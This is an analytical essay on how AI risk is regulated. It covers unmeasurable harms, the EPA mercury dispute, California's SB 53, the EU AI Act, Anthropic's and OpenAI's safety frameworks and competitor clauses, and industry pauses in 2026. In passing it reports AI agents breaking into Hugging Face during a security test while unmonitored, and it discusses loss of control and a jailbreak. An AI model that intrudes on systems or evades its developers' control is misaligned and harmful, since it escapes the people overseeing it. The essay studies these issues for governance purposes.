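Such proposals can still serve the company that makes them. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators when Amodei asked Congress to require them, though the rule might still be a good one. Two years earlier, the former staffer had told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to codify what it already does, because its own costs hardly change while its competitors have to catch up.

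## Harms that are hard to measure

A regulator can identify a danger and still leave it out of its risk estimates because the harm is hard to measure. The standard method multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity. Suppose a chemical agency compares two plants. At the first, a tank leaks about once in ten years and each leak costs $2 million to clean up, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. The second plant steadily releases traces of a compound that may impair children's memory, though nobody knows at what dose. The plant has also spoiled a stretch of river where people used to swim. The agency's economist has no figure for either harm and leaves both blank in the spreadsheet. The blanks count as zero in the total, so the agency sends its inspectors to the first plant.

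Harms that have been quantified tend to take precedence over harms that haven't, even when nobody has decided that they matter more. Kaminski connects this tendency with the shared history of risk analysis, insurance and statistics. An insurer needs to know how often a loss occurs and how much money it involves, and both are easiest to establish for losses that are common, physical and quick to appear.

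### What a probability requires

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows from experience what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight called this risk. Under uncertainty, there is no series of similar cases from which to calculate such a share. John Maynard Keynes later gave the prospect of a European war as an example of uncertainty, and thought nobody had a scientific basis for calculating its probability.

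The science-policy scholar Andy Stirling has since added two more situations. He asks whether people know and agree on the possible outcomes, and whether anyone can estimate their probabilities. The answers form a grid, and one technology can raise problems in every part of it.

| Situation | Are the outcomes known and agreed? | Can anyone estimate the probabilities? | At a chemical plant | In AI |
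|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes | Yes | A common valve fails at a known rate | A tool that reads medical scans has a long record of errors |
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | A reactor of a new design might explode | A model might help someone make a biological weapon |
| Ambiguity | No, because people disagree about what counts as harm or how much it matters | Yes | Swimmers and employees disagree about the value of a clean river | A hiring tool is fair by one definition and unfair by another |
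| Ignorance | No, because nobody has thought of them | No | A compound has an effect that no one has looked for | A system fails in a way that no one has imagined |

Multiplying probability by severity is sound in the first row. In the other rows it still produces a number if someone supplies the inputs, but that number hides a guess or a value judgement. Kaminski gives the example of American regulators who had only animal studies to go on when they set limits for carcinogens in food. They converted the results to human terms with a factor of one hundred, which they had chosen more by intuition than by science. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls it a "science charade" when experts present policy choices as technical ones, which outsiders seldom know enough to notice.

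Refusing to guess at the size of a harm can be worse than guessing. Kaminski cites the law professor Daniel Farber, who observed that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not consider terrorist attacks, because it could not quantify them.

### The people behind the average

Kaminski argues that when regulators overlook harms they can't measure, they also overlook the people who suffer them. Risk analysis looks at populations, and officials have often calculated acceptable exposure for an average person, typically a white adult man. Anyone who differs from that average may face more danger than officials calculated. A modest benefit to millions can also outweigh a severe harm to a few people. Those few must organise to object, which takes time and money, and risk regulation often doesn't compensate them when it fails to protect them.

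She expects the same with AI, particularly for harms to privacy, dignity and autonomy. A bank can add up the losses from identity theft, but there is no comparable way to put a monetary figure on the harm of living under surveillance.

Kaminski notes that risk regulation can sometimes be qualitative, and she thinks it may be a good enough fit for AI in many respects. Her argument is strongest where officials have to weigh one sum of money against another.

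### Pricing mercury

Mercury from American power plants is the clearest case. Coal contains traces of mercury, which goes up the chimney, settles in lakes and rivers, and turns into methylmercury, a poison that builds up in fish. If a pregnant woman eats the fish, the poison can damage her child's developing brain. In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the mercury, acid gases and other toxic pollutants that coal- and oil-fired plants could emit. Its economists estimated that the industry would spend $9.6 billion a year to comply, and that removing the toxic pollutants would bring measurable benefits of $4 million to $6 million a year. The costs were thus 1,600 to 2,400 times the measurable benefits, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Implications of Michigan v. EPA for Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants*.

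The smaller figure covers very little. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023) explains that the agency had managed to price only one effect of these pollutants, the loss of IQ points in children whose families ate freshwater fish they had caught for recreation. The agency's 2011 impact analysis (EPA) converted that loss into lost future earnings. The $4 million to $6 million therefore excludes heart attacks, cancer, lung and kidney damage, and harm to fish-eating birds and mammals. The analysis also did not account for the uneven distribution of the harm, which falls most heavily on people who live on the fish they catch. These people, many of them poor or members of Native American tribes, are the kind Kaminski has in mind.

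The costs of regulation are much easier to price than its benefits. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Michigan v. EPA* points out that an agency can look up what the equipment and monitoring will cost, while the benefits of cleaner air are diffuse and continue indefinitely. Comparing the two in money therefore tends to favour the industry, even before anyone has argued about values.

The rule's total benefits still far exceeded its costs, because of pollutants it wasn't aimed at. Equipment that removes toxic metals and acid gases also removes fine particles and sulphur dioxide, and economists had good enough data to put a dollar value on deaths from fine particles. With these additional gains, called co-benefits or ancillary benefits, the total reached $37 billion to $90 billion a year. EPA's 2023 document describes that range as net benefits, after costs, but the *Harvard Law Review*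 gives it as the total. Subtracting the $9.6 billion in costs leaves roughly $27 billion to $80 billion, and $80 billion is the largest surplus Justice Elena Kagan mentioned in her dissent, which supports the *Review*'s reading. The priced benefits of removing the toxic pollutants, which was the rule's purpose, made up less than 0.02 percent of the total.

Twenty-three states and many industry groups challenged the rule, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. Congress had told the EPA to regulate power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and the agency had made that finding without considering cost. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that nobody would think it rational to make an industry spend billions for "a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". The Court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis, and it left open whether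 co-benefits could count. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program expected that any later lawsuit would also depend partly on how the agency calculated net benefits.

The EPA's later decisions on mercury depended on how officials treated the harms they could not price. In 2016 the agency considered the cost and confirmed that regulation was appropriate. In 2020, under a new administration, it mainly compared the cost with the single effect it could price, and concluded the opposite. In 2023 it reversed itself again, after weighing all the known harms, priced or not, against the burden on the industry. The evidence on mercury had grown stronger in the meantime, but the reversals came mostly from changes in method. The agency admitted that reasonable people could reach different conclusions using its preferred method. Relying on judgement therefore has a drawback too, because later officials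 can judge differently.

The emission limits stayed in force throughout. By 2017 mercury emissions from power plants had fallen 86 percent from their 2010 level, partly because of changes in the energy market. The agency also concluded that its $9.6 billion cost estimate, which had seemed the most reliable number in the dispute, was probably much too high, because plants installed fewer controls than predicted and paid less for them.

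Co-benefits saved the formal calculation only because mercury happens to be emitted with a pollutant whose harms economists know how to price. Many harms do not occur alongside one that can be priced.

### What California's definition leaves out

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by harms that can be counted: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

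Some imaginary cases show where the definition stops:

- Thousands of firms use a hiring model that wrongly rejects a million applicants from one ethnic group. Nobody dies and no property is lost.
- A chatbot deepens its users' depression, and 200 of them kill themselves over a year. That is four times the limit, but on an ordinary reading it is 200 incidents.
- Fraudsters use a model to cheat ten million people out of $200 each. The total is $2 billion, and no single theft comes near the limit.
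- Generated articles leave voters unable to tell true reports from false ones, or a small group uses AI to make itself impossible to vote out. This could be worse than all the other cases, but deaths and dollars would not capture it.

The harms from the chatbot and the fraud can be measured without much difficulty, since coroners count suicides and banks count losses. The law excludes these harms because it counts each incident separately.

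*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes a similar effect in estimates of probability, which depend on what the assessor treats as the event. If a chatbot seriously harms a user in one conversation out of a million, each conversation looks safe. But if people have ten million conversations with it in a year, about ten will end in serious harm, and the chance of a year without any is less than one in 20,000, assuming the conversations are independent. Both figures are accurate, and a company that wants a low risk score will prefer the one for a single conversation.

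Companies also have little reason to look for these harms. Kolt (2024) notes that the leading AI laboratories are under heavy pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the damage their systems do. Other laws cover part of the gap. Statutes on discrimination, fraud and consumer protection apply to AI, and in 2025 California passed a separate law on companion chatbots that deals with suicide. There is no obvious statute for the concentration of power or harm to public debate.

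### Fundamental rights as risk levels

The EU AI Act defines risk in the usual way, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the harms it covers include violations of fundamental rights such as dignity, data protection, non-discrimination and a fair trial.

Legislators turned these rights into risk levels by sorting uses of AI in advance. They banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, because they considered the interference with workers' rights unacceptable. Systems that do this for medical or safety purposes are exempt from the ban but count as high-risk. The high-risk list also includes systems that help judges interpret the law.

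In its 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act, the European Commission stated that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money, and Gasiola and colleagues found no method of calculation in its later guidelines either. Legislators can classify uses without such a method because classification is a political decision. Companies have more difficulty, because the provider of a high-risk system must estimate its risks and reduce them until the remainder is acceptable. A provider may also decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk in its particular use, and so avoid the high-risk requirements. The draft Act called for testing against "probabilistic thresholds", and Kaminski asked how anyone could do that for dignity or autonomy.

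Some legal scholars think that measuring the value of a right contradicts the idea of having one, because they regard a right as a boundary that others may not cross, however much they would gain. Gasiola and colleagues reply that rights and quantification are compatible. Courts already weigh rights against one another and sometimes put a price on a breach. For example, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay one person €400 for unlawfully sending his data abroad. Where a monetary value makes no sense, officials can rank violations instead. As courts repeatedly decide which of two rights should give way, their judgments gradually reveal an order of severity, which a coarse scale from low to very high can supplement.

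The paper also questions multiplying probability by severity. The standard measure, expected risk, is the sum of P(E) × s(E) over all events E, where P(E) is the probability of an event and s(E) its severity. A system with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a harm of severity 1,000 has an expected risk of 1, and so does a system with an even chance of causing a harm of severity 2. A regulator that investigates only scores above 10 would ignore both. A severity-first regulator discards minor harms before estimating the probabilities of the rest, so it would investigate the first system and ignore the second.

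Gasiola and colleagues find that the Act itself follows this order. The ban on police use of live biometric identification in public places, which has some exceptions, depends on the severity of the interference. Probability is considered later, for example when a provider argues that a listed system is harmless in practice. The Act also balances the harm to rights against the purpose of the system, and then the remaining risk against the burden of regulation.

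This is a convincing account of how legislators can classify uses without inventing prices for harms, but it helps less with what companies do afterwards. A ranking shows that one violation is worse than another but not by how much, so nobody can properly multiply a rank by a probability or add ranks up over a million people. The coarse scale does include those differences in severity, but only because somebody chose them.

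Gasiola and colleagues recognise that companies could exploit the freedom to choose how they estimate probability, and call this risk hacking. A provider that estimates probability only from recorded cases has a reason to record few, because the estimate is zero if there are none. A cautious assessor would use the upper end of the plausible range. After 1,000 independent trials without harm, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, by the usual 95 percent standard. Gasiola and colleagues warn that systems may end up in too low a risk category if providers choose the method themselves, so they recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

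### Catastrophes without a track record

A catastrophic loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that is doing enormous damage, has never happened, so there is no frequency to calculate, and nobody can run an experiment to measure the risk. A record of small failures doesn't help much either, because in complex systems many tiny events coexist with a few huge ones. Kaminski quotes a physicist's comparison with a planet where height follows this pattern, so that most inhabitants are very short but nobody is surprised to see one a hundred feet tall.

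Writers who accept that the probability of harm is unknown disagree about how regulators should respond. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) argues that managing risk differs from coping with uncertainty, and that rules built on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. Howell considers some harm inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for particular uses to generic ones. By contrast, an article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty alone is no reason to wait, because policymakers have long acted on dangers they could not calculate precisely, including climate change and pandemics. The article accepts that they might still decline to regulate if they expect the benefits of AI, which are also uncertain, to outweigh the dangers.

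Howell's argument is strongest for ignorance, the last row of Stirling's grid, since regulators cannot write a rule naming a danger that nobody has thought of. However, people have described loss of control in detail and lack only its probability, so regulators can prepare for it as they do for a pandemic.

AI companies deal with harms that are hard to measure by testing what a model can do. To estimate how likely terrorists are to kill thousands of people with a model's help, a company would need facts about terrorists that it doesn't have. It can more easily test whether the model can guide a novice through the steps. Capability thresholds are based on what the model can do, so they apply however likely an attack is.

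American lawmakers had done something similar with toxic air pollution. From 1970 the EPA had to identify each dangerous pollutant and work out a safe level before it could set limits, and in twenty years it regulated only seven substances. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and told the agency to base limits on what the best-performing plants in each industry already achieved, without first assessing the risk. The EPA could then set emissions standards while scientists were still arguing about doses. Congress made an exception for power plants. It expected other rules to clean them up, so it made the agency decide separately whether to regulate them. That exception led to the dispute over the price of mercury.

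A measure used in place of a probability has to rise and fall with the danger it stands for. The mercury rule lets plants measure fine particles instead of toxic metals other than mercury, which works because those metals mostly travel with the particles. Nobody has established a comparable relation between a model's abilities and the chance of a catastrophe. The danger of losing control of a model also depends heavily on what the model tends to do and what it has access to. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage partly reflects this by including access and autonomy.

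A company also makes unstated judgements about probability when it decides where to put a threshold. Setting it at help for novices, for example, implies that enough novices would try to cause harm and that existing obstacles would not stop them. If the company presents such a judgement as a purely technical finding, it repeats the charade Wagner describes.

### Unmeasured or out of scope?

Difficulty of measurement does not explain well which harms AI rules leave out. Loss of control is among the hardest harms to measure, yet it appears in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and on the compulsory list in the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 does not cover suicides and frauds that happen one at a time, which people can count. The Code makes discrimination optional, although an auditor can compare how often a model rejects applicants from different groups. The Code's drafters based that choice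 mainly on the capabilities of advanced models and the duties of other firms, not on difficulty of measurement.

The main reason is therefore scope. California's legislators set out to write a law about catastrophes, and the European drafters chose a narrow reading of systemic risk. A preference for countable harms may still have influenced those choices. Legislators may have picked deaths and dollars partly because they make a duty definite, though the definition doesn't show their motives. OpenAI also included measurability among the criteria it adopted when it stopped tracking persuasion.

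Kaminski's objection applies more directly to the EU's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules cover rights, but a company can still estimate severity and probability in a way that hides a violation. Better measurement would help there, especially if the Commission prescribed the method. It would not help the million rejected job applicants under SB 53, because the legislature would have to change the definition to cover them.

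## Setting the level of acceptable risk

Once a regulator has listed and estimated the harms, someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Suppose the chemical agency's engineers calculate that a riverside plant will have a serious leak about once in 200 years. They can check the calculation, but they can't determine from it whether that rate is acceptable. A second containment wall would reduce the rate to once in 2,000 years and cost $30 million, and the owners say they would rather close the plant than build it. The people downstream, the plant's employees and the industry minister will probably disagree about the wall. If the agency then publishes the rating "medium risk, inspect every two years", its decision about how much risk to accept looks like an engineering result.

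Black and Baldwin regard the choice of risk appetite as political, and add that a regulator can't make it alone. It needs a "political licence", meaning enough political support to act aggressively against firms. Risk-based regulators are especially vulnerable to criticism because the public expects protection from every danger, while they openly rank firms and give some of them little attention. When a firm rated low-risk fails, the public can see that officials had chosen not to examine it closely. In a crisis, the regulator may lose the freedom to set its own risk appetite.

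### Light-touch supervision in Britain

Before the banking crisis of 2007–9, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had legal and political grounds for leniency. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 required it to consider "the desirability of maintaining the competitive position of the United Kingdom". A stricter rule might have made a bank failure less likely, but the FSA had to consider that it might also send business abroad. Governments repeatedly praised the country's "light touch" regulation as an advantage in competing with New York for financial business.

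Black and Baldwin argue that this climate affected most of the FSA's work. It limited the new powers that officials devised and softened their enforcement. Officials also held back from revising the regime because they knew the government did not want tougher controls. In February 2009 the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, and the governor of the Bank of England, Mervyn King, both emphasised to a parliamentary committee the hostility they would have met from politicians and the markets if they had tried to make the banks rein in their activities.

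Officials explaining a disaster have a reason to blame the political climate, and the crash had other causes. The FSA trusted credit-rating agencies and the banks themselves to spread the risks of complicated loans safely, and its staff were poorly equipped to examine the banks' models. But officials did not invent the political pressure afterwards, since Parliament had written the competitiveness duty into law years before the crash. The causes are also hard to separate, because a supervisor who expects no support for a tough decision has less reason to look for grounds for one.

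### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The thresholds in AI companies' frameworks are not statements of acceptable risk, though readers can easily mistake them for that. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on risk, for example that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as breaking into well-protected computers without human help. The paper considers risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommends that companies set a risk threshold first, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for their decisions. It also says that regulators should ultimately define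 the risk thresholds.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe acceptable risk in words instead of probabilities. OpenAI deploys a model at its High level only once the risks are "sufficiently minimized". The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. How much risk may remain therefore depends on the leadership's risk appetite.

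American law also leaves the acceptable level of risk open. SB 53 specifies how many deaths make a catastrophe, but not how probable a catastrophe may become before a developer has to stop. Britain's Parliament at least stated publicly that the FSA should consider competitiveness, whereas an AI company weighs its own competitive position when it decides what risk to accept, and it benefits from setting a lenient limit.

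### Anthropic's if-then commitment

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic tried to fix the limits in advance through if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and would pause if they weren't ready in time. The third level, ASL-3, requires stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

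Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank until it knew more. In February 2026, it explained that it had hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies and that a model reaching an important threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by governments, looked difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone.

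Part of this plan worked. Anthropic built better filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons because it had to meet ASL-3, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

The thresholds worked less well, because models did not cross them at a clear moment. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high, and a large laboratory trial did not settle the question. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

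This ambiguity is more dangerous when one of the possible conclusions would be expensive for the developer. Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to add very costly safeguards or stop work if it declared that a model had reached an upper threshold. According to GovAI, Anthropic itself argued that this gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds reached. A chemical plant would have the same problem if it had to close whenever its own chemist found too much solvent in the drain, and the chemist's instrument couldn't settle close cases. The chemist could avoid a closure without lying, simply by asking for another test.

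### Version 3.0 and its successors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic blamed ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher safety levels that one company could hardly meet alone. To illustrate the last problem, it cited a report on protecting model weights in which the think tank RAND says its highest standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

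Version 3.0 also separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company commits to maintaining at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Protecting model weights against theft by governments is now only an industry recommendation, as is making a "strong argument", at certain thresholds, that a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. GovAI points out that Anthropic had previously presented some of these recommendations as its own commitments.

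The rules on automated research changed in the same direction. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. At that threshold, the company committed to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects that it calls "nonbinding".

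Nonbinding goals can still lead companies to act. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for attacking its own safeguards against biological weapons, nearly three months before the target date. However, Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

Four more revisions followed between April and July 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to redaction and review. Anthropic's July *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the separate industry recommendations and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The April clarification allows Anthropic to pause whenever it sees fit but doesn't require it to.

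Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its automated-research threshold gives some support to the argument that a company will more readily declare a threshold met when doing so has milder consequences for it. But this is only one case, and the milder consequences also mean that the declaration no longer forces the company to stop.

### The dispute over the pause commitment

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked version 3.0 at first and became more favourable as they studied it. Their main concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and possibly government intervention, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They doubted that there would be the same reaction if Anthropic found the danger too high in a Risk Report and justified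 release anyway. They also feared that companies which had copied Anthropic's original policy would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports.

Many people believed that Anthropic's old promise to pause was binding, but a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. GovAI criticises Anthropic for not correcting this impression. The reviewers had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they were less troubled than others when it dropped the promise.

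GovAI defends the change by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, but then it would have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote to proceed anyway, which would have rewarded it for arguing that the extra risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could abandon the promise openly and publish more information, which GovAI considers the best option. The company did not lower any existing safeguards, and its Risk Reports also cover some models that only its own staff use.

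Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defends it on practical grounds. In the post that GovAI cites, he acknowledges that the biggest change was the move away from implied commitments to pause. He stresses how much work ASL-3 took and says that RAND's highest security standard is out of reach for now. He also thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely. GovAI replies that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it than it has.

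Karnofsky and GovAI are right that a promise has little value if nobody expects the company to keep it. The weaker part of the defence is the assumption that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders. That is Anthropic's judgement of itself, and any company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can use the same argument to keep developing AI.

### Competitor clauses

Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions in response to competitors from the beginning, but the second version made this much easier. In 2023 the company reserved the right to do so in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.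 Anthropic would then also make the case for regulation to the US government.

GovAI explains that before Version 3.0, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards for future models and could relax them if others did not follow. It now starts with more modest safeguards and adds stronger ones if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and if the cost is comparable. Competition could therefore raise standards as well as lower them.

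OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 says that OpenAI may reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

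### How marginal risk adds up

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for a single decision. If terrorists can already get dangerous help from one company's unprotected model, a second company prevents little harm by withholding a similar one. The problem is that when every company reasons this way, each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, and each company's rule allows it to release a model that raises the existing risk by up to a tenth. Four companies each release two models a year, and every model raises the risk by the full tenth. After three years and 24 releases, every company has followed its rule, but the risk has grown about tenfold, to almost 1 percent a year (0.1 × 1.1<sup>24</sup>).

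A fixed baseline would stop this. If every company had to compare the total with the original 0.1 percent, the first release would use up the whole allowance and the second would fail. OpenAI does something similar in one place, where it defines High capability in biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021. But its competitor clause covers the safeguards it requires once a model reaches that level, so the fixed definition doesn't stop the company from reducing them.

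The second problem arises even if the risk does not grow from release to release. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 percent if no company offers a dangerous model and 5 percent if at least one does, and two companies each offer such a model. Either company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would not reduce the risk, because attackers would use the other. Each model therefore has a marginal risk of zero, and neither company counts the extra 4 percentage points as its own.

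OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its competitor slows the decline but may not stop it. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and two companies with such a clause score 9 and 7 when a newcomer enters with a 3. The second company can drop to 4 and still be above the newcomer, and the first can then drop to 5. OpenAI's other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should prevent this, but only if the company measures the increase from the original level of risk rather than the level after its last reduction in safeguards.

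These figures are invented, and the mechanism depends on companies using their clauses. Anthropic's Risk Reports offer some protection because they assess overall risk as well as marginal risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve decisions that rely on marginal risk, which makes the argument harder to use unnoticed. But neither measure limits total risk. Financial regulators had a similar problem before 2007, when British officials felt constrained by competition from other countries' rules.

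### Models held back in 2026

Companies have nevertheless delayed their own models. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the *Preparedness Framework* required the slowdown.

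Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra jobs remained stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would increase the computing needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20 percent.

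After the pause, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, formally designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. The second reason OpenAI gave for the August slowdown was that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July. Astra was not involved in that attack. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

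The slowdown on Astra is therefore good evidence that a written limit can restrain a company, even before the company is certain that a model has reached it. The broader pause is weaker evidence, because a serious security failure also prompted it. OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, and no outside body has to approve any new limits.

Anthropic's delays in November were more clearly voluntary. Besides pausing general releases until it had improved its filters against misuse, it restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the six weeks as a delay to a release, but the passage from Amodei's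 essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shows that pretraining was delayed, from November to January.

Amodei wanted the time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he was prepared to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

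Anthropic thus paused nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which counts against the simplest prediction about version 3.0. But its executives chose the standard and will decide when the company has met it. Investors did not show the hostility that Turner and King described. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a six-month pause.

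Governments can also overrule a company's decision about acceptable risk. According to *AI #173*, a newsletter by the commentator thezvi, the White House used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The administration acted because Amazon had told it about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Officials telephoned Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, but they imposed the controls anyway. Black and Baldwin's warning about regulators in a crisis applied here to a company, which within days lost the power to set its own risk appetite.

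### Proposals for shared limits

If companies lower their standards because they fear their competitors, a common limit would give them less reason to do so. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining collective action among the leading laboratories with government measures that change their incentives. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a specific form of agreement.

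*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a plan under which developers would agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. The limits would rise as confidence in safety and human abilities grew. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it did not specify where the limit should be or how a developer would pass.

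OpenAI proposed using perplexity, alongside other tests, to help locate the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better predictions. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The measure is attractive because it is a single figure that several companies could calculate on the same text.

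However, perplexity is an imperfect indicator of how dangerous a model is. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous. The other tests would have to cover abilities gained this way.

Even a perfect measure of ability would provide only a capability threshold, and the companies would still have to agree how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's plan would reduce the pressure to copy the least careful competitor, but only if that competitor signed the agreement and someone could check that it complied.

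Amodei's essay, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, assigned more of the job to government. It described two ways to slow development: limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or blocking the training and release of models above certain thresholds until safety had improved to match. Amodei preferred the second because it rewards companies for building safeguards. Under new legislation, the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause was warranted.

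This would restore the 2023 if-then rule as a public duty that a company could no longer escape by editing its own policy. It would also apply to competitors within American jurisdiction, which addresses part of Anthropic's reason for abandoning the original promise. The federal body would need a political licence of its own. An official who stopped a training run would face the objection that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which Amodei himself accepts. The FSA faced a milder version of that argument, about losing business to New York.

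## Measuring risk with the company's own models and tests

A public authority can set a strict limit on risk and still let companies measure how close they are to it. Bank regulators did this in Basel II. The Basel Committee decided how safe a bank had to be, but let large banks set their capital with internal models, meaning their own statistical models of their losses. Each of these banks estimated how risky its loans were, and a lower estimate let it hold less capital. Economists have since compared these estimates with what happened to the loans, so there is good evidence on what companies do when they measure their own risks.

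Under the 1988 accord, a bank had to hold the same capital against nearly every corporate loan, whether the borrower was sound or close to bankruptcy. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) recounts critics' complaint that this rewarded a bank for choosing the riskier of two loans, which paid more interest and required no extra capital. The Committee relied on the banks because they already assessed their borrowers, and officials could not assess every borrower in the country themselves.

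### The capital formula

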